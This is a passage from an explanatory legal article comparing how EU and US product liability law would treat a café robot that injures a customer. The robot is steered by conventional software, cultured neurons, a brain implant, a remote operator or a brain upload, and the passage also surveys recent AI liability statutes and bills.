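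The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that a non-specialist can follow. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the maker does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
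- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the injury. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Four countries with a law in place

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith, and Baird (2026) listed the same three in September. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. At least four of the 27 states had therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn.

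Delay in adopting the directive could hurt claimants. A person can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Someone hurt by a robot bought in Vienna at Christmas might be unable to rely on the new presumptions, or might have to sue the Austrian state for failing to provide them.

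The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The proposal used the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so someone injured by a living computer might have had to prove that nerve cells are "machine-based" to benefit from these rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so negligence remains a matter for national law.

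### One accident, five controllers

Suppose a robot carrying drinks in a café turns sharply in 2027 and knocks down a woman. She breaks her hip, and her losses come to 100,000 euros or dollars. The robot's body is always the same model, first sold in 2027, and only what steers it changes from case to case. The table compares a café in Hamburg with one in Denver.

| What steers the robot | Most likely defendant | What she has to show | Weak point in Hamburg | Weak point in Denver |
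|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | Robot's maker | A defect that caused the turn | Few, if the malfunction is obvious | Cost of proving that a safer design was possible |
| Nerve cells on a chip | Robot's maker or the cells' supplier | A defect that caused the turn | The defect may have arisen after the sale | The defendant may argue that human tissue isn't a product |
| User's brain–computer interface | Interface's maker, or the user and his employer | Whether the decoder or the user went wrong | Nothing was defective if the user steered badly | Federal approval of an implant may block the claim |
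| Remote operator | Operator's employer | Carelessness, or an unsafe connection | The employer may prove that it chose and supervised the operator well | The operator may be an independent contractor |
| Upload | Company that runs it | A defect if it is a product, carelessness if it is a person | Its legal status | Its legal status |

If the robot waiter uses conventional software, the woman in Hamburg has a good case and doesn't need to find the faulty line of code. A robot that runs into someone standing still is close to the Directive's example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

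The woman in Denver can also sue the maker. American courts still disagree about whether software by itself is a product, but a robot is one. A claim about faulty design will be difficult because she will usually have to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Claimants often do this by pointing to a safer alternative, such as programming the robot to slow down near people. She will need expert witnesses, who could cost a large part of what she hopes to win.

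How the law divides blame may matter more to the victim than any of this. Suppose the café was also careless, because it sent the robot through a crowded doorway, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the café and 40% to the maker. Then the café goes bankrupt. In Hamburg the maker owes the full 100,000 euros, because under the Directive another party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. In Colorado each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the woman in Denver gets 40,000 dollars.

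### Cells that change after the sale

Nerve cells on a chip have already steered a robot dog, so they could plausibly steer a robot waiter. The robot's maker is liable for every component it builds in. The chip's supplier is also liable if the cells made the robot unsafe, unless it proves that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions. A supplier that sold untrained cells could reasonably argue this, because the robot's maker decided what to teach them.

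The makers' best defense in Hamburg is that the defect arose after the sale. A maker is not liable if it proves that this is probably what happened. The Directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, a missing software update, a related digital service or a substantial modification, if the maker still controls these things. But nerve cells are not software, so if a culture passed every test on the day of the sale and rewired itself over the following month, the maker could argue that the defect was new and that none of the exceptions applied.

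The argument should probably fail. When the robot was sold, its cells already tended to rewire themselves, and the maker knew this. On this view, the defect is the lack of a safeguard, such as a separate sensor that stops the robot when someone is in front of it, and that safeguard was missing from the start.

The woman could also argue that the rewiring was a substantial modification. According to a recital, such a modification can result from "the continuous learning of an AI system". The maker might reply that living cells are not an AI system, and the court would have to return to the definition in the AI Act.

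Her case would be easier if the cells were in a data center and steered the robot over a network. They would then be part of a digital service that the robot needs, and the Directive expressly denies the timing defense for defects in a service within the maker's control. Moving the same cells inside the robot arguably should not leave the maker better off.

A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may limit this *development-risk defense*. Finland's draft law omits it, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). Reed Smith notes that Germany denies the defense for products of genetic engineering. A maker that genetically modified its neurons might therefore be unable to use the defense in Germany, even though a competitor with unmodified cells could.

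The culture may die before the trial. A court can only order a company to disclose evidence it still has, so the death of the cells would not in itself lead the court to presume a defect. To get that presumption, the woman would have to rely on the obvious malfunction or on technical complexity. The Directive mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a court should find nerve cells at least as complex. Under American law, a company that lets the cells die when it expects a lawsuit risks a penalty for destroying evidence. Even if the company kept the cells alive, they would keep changing, so the evidence would not be fully preserved.

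The robot's use of living cells would help the Denver woman's case in one respect. She may need to show that a safer design was available, and the obvious alternative is ordinary software, which can steer a robot around a café more reliably than any cell culture built so far.

### Infected blood

Courts have already decided whether human cells can be a defective product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people in England sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period when these infections happened, they had no test to identify the infected bags. The blood authorities accepted that blood was a product but argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions.

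Mr Justice Burton decided for the patients. He held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, whether or not the authorities could have avoided the infection. He also rejected the development-risk defense, because the authorities knew of the danger even though they couldn't detect it in a particular bag.

This reasoning fits neuronal cultures well, because their makers know that cultures vary and that some perform badly, so they could not easily call a bad one an undiscoverable risk. The judgment interpreted the 1985 European rules, but it does not bind a German court. English judges have since moved away from part of it, and in two cases about artificial hips they were willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided the risk. Even on that approach, the café robot's maker would struggle, because a café can do without neurons, while hospitals had no substitute for blood.

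American law took the opposite approach. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1970 that a hospital could be strictly liable for infected blood, and the state's legislature overturned the result the next year. Nearly every state now has a "blood shield" statute, which typically treats the supply of blood, and often of other tissue, as a service, so patients can sue for negligence but not for a defective product. Legislators feared that strict liability would make blood scarce or very expensive.

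A maker of biocomputers might hope to use these statutes, since its neurons come from human donors. Heavy processing of the donated material would not rule this out. A California court applied that state's statute to a clotting medicine made from the pooled plasma of many donors.

The bigger obstacle for the maker is how the tissue is used. California's statute covers blood that someone intends to inject or transfuse into a human body, and statutes on tissue mostly concern transplants, so a chip in a robot fits neither. The maker could make a stronger argument from the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which judges often follow. It excludes human blood and tissue "even when provided commercially" and does not mention transplants. But the exclusion exists to protect the supply of medical treatment, which the café's robot does not provide, so a court would very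 likely treat the device as a product.

The shield would be much more likely to cover an implant that carried laboratory-grown neurons into a patient's brain. The law could then treat the same cells as part of a service when a surgeon implants them and as part of a product when they carry drinks. In Europe the Directive would cover both, though a country may keep a special liability system that already existed in July 1985.

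### A person at the controls

Suppose instead that the robot's driver is a paralyzed man who works for the café and steers through a brain implant. If the decoder misread his signals, the woman in Hamburg can claim from the implant's maker. She can also claim from the robot's maker if that company built in the interface or authorized the connection, but not if the robot merely accepts such devices. If the man chose the wrong direction, nothing was defective, and she has to prove that he or the café was careless.

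It may be hard to tell which of these happened, because the best record of what the man intended is the same brain signal that the decoder had to interpret. If control was shared, a copilot may also have altered the movement. But she doesn't have to prove that the software was the only cause. If a defect contributed to the harm, the man's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes her.

Negligence also requires a voluntary act. Schippers and colleagues found that overheard talk can trigger speech interfaces. If it triggered the implant, the man did not steer the robot into her. He might still be negligent if he knew this could happen and chose to work in a noisy café.

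In Denver, the claim against the implant's maker could fail for a different reason. A high-risk implant normally needs full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval blocks claims under state law that would impose safety requirements different from the FDA's. The woman could still sue if the maker had broken the FDA's requirements. This obstacle would be smaller if the device were a headband that had never needed approval, so more careful review could leave her with a weaker claim. She might do better suing the café, because American employers are generally liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work.

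This rule also helps her if the driver is a remote operator, but usually only if he is an employee. A company that hires independent contractors abroad, as Nate did for its shopping app, may argue that it isn't responsible for their mistakes. In Germany, an employer can escape this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee properly, though a court may still hold it liable for organizing the work badly.

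The woman in Hamburg has a product claim if the robot lost its connection and kept moving. Under a recital, a product can be defective if it "fails to maintain safety" when it goes offline. Her claim is less clear if the operator merely looked away. His steering might count as a related service, which would make the robot's maker liable without proof of carelessness. But the Directive refers to a *digital* service, and its examples, such as live traffic data and voice assistants, run mainly on software. If a court excludes human steering from related services, a maker could reduce its strict liability by putting a person in charge, even where software would be safer.

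### An upload as product, agent or person

An upload is software, so at first sight it is a product. The company that runs it can't avoid the Directive by keeping it in-house, because anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. It is harder to decide how much safety people may expect from an upload. Human waiters occasionally bump into guests, and they are liable only if they were careless. If a court held an upload doing the same job to the standard of a well-designed robot, a moment's inattention could be a defect.

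The company might prefer to call the upload its agent, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. The woman would then have to prove carelessness. In the United States, an agent has to be a legal person, so this argument implies that the upload is one. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A company that denied its upload was a person could hardly claim to be the upload's employer.

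If a court did recognize the upload as a person, she could be sued, but she might own nothing and be unable to get insurance. If she had an employer, it would often have to pay for harm caused by her carelessness. The company that made her might still be liable for faulty work. If errors in tracing her synapses had damaged her sense of balance, the company would be in much the same position as the maker of an artificial leg that gave way and made its wearer fall onto a bystander.

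Personhood would therefore protect the upload but leave the people she injured somewhat worse off. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for drivers, so they would not need to keep uploads as property to make sure victims got paid.

### How being AI can still change a claim

The AI Act creates no general right to compensation, but its safety duties can affect who wins a claim. Breaking a mandatory safety rule, such as a requirement to equip a product to keep records, can lead a court to presume that the product is defective.

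Suppose a later model of the robot is a high-risk AI system, the Act's duties apply to it, and it keeps no log. The woman in Hamburg can ask the court to presume that it was defective. If the robot ran entirely on hand-written rules, the AI Act would not require a log, and she would need another basis for her claim, such as the safety rules for machinery. The same would be true if the robot ran on living cells and its maker persuaded a court that they are not an AI system. Some breaches of the Act would not help her, such as failing to tell customers they are talking to an AI, because that duty is not meant to prevent physical injuries like a broken hip.

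Similarly, in American courts, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that occurred.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of a living computer might therefore claim that the computer's nerve cells are not AI, so that it could blame them. That would help the maker little, because a manufacturer can't ordinarily escape product liability by blaming its own product.

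### Colorado's split and two bills in Congress

Colorado's act on automated decision-making has courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed, but only in discrimination cases. Suppose a recruitment firm in Denver ranks applicants with a computer built from nerve cells, and a woman wins $100,000 because the ranking discriminated against her. If the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the firm 30%, the developer owes $70,000 and the firm owes $30,000. She could collect the full amount from either of them only if existing law allows it, because the act does not expand joint liability.

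The developer pays only if the firm used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This matters most to small firms, which often have to accept a large supplier's terms. The developer and the firm must both keep records for at least three years, which should help a court work out who was at fault.

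A parts supplier can also count as a developer if it designed or marketed a component for such tools, but not if somebody built the component into one without the supplier's knowledge. A company that sold nerve-cell computers for general research would owe nothing under this rule if a customer secretly used one for hiring. The act does not change product liability law, so it makes no difference to the woman in the café.

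The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about safety. A business that used a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Like the MIND Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

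The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would move in the opposite direction. It would shield developers from many lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published technical information about their systems. Supporters argue that professionals are well placed to judge a tool and should be responsible for relying on it. That argument is weak in the café example because the woman by the door never chose to rely on any tool.

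The AI LEAD Act would make a right to sue depend on a definition of AI, which product liability law has so far not required. The definition is broad, covering software and tools that help to make predictions or decisions by machine learning, statistical models or other computational methods. It would include credit scorecards, the software around a neuronal culture, and brain emulations. Passing the Act would therefore classify brain emulations as products without Congress having debated whether they might be people.
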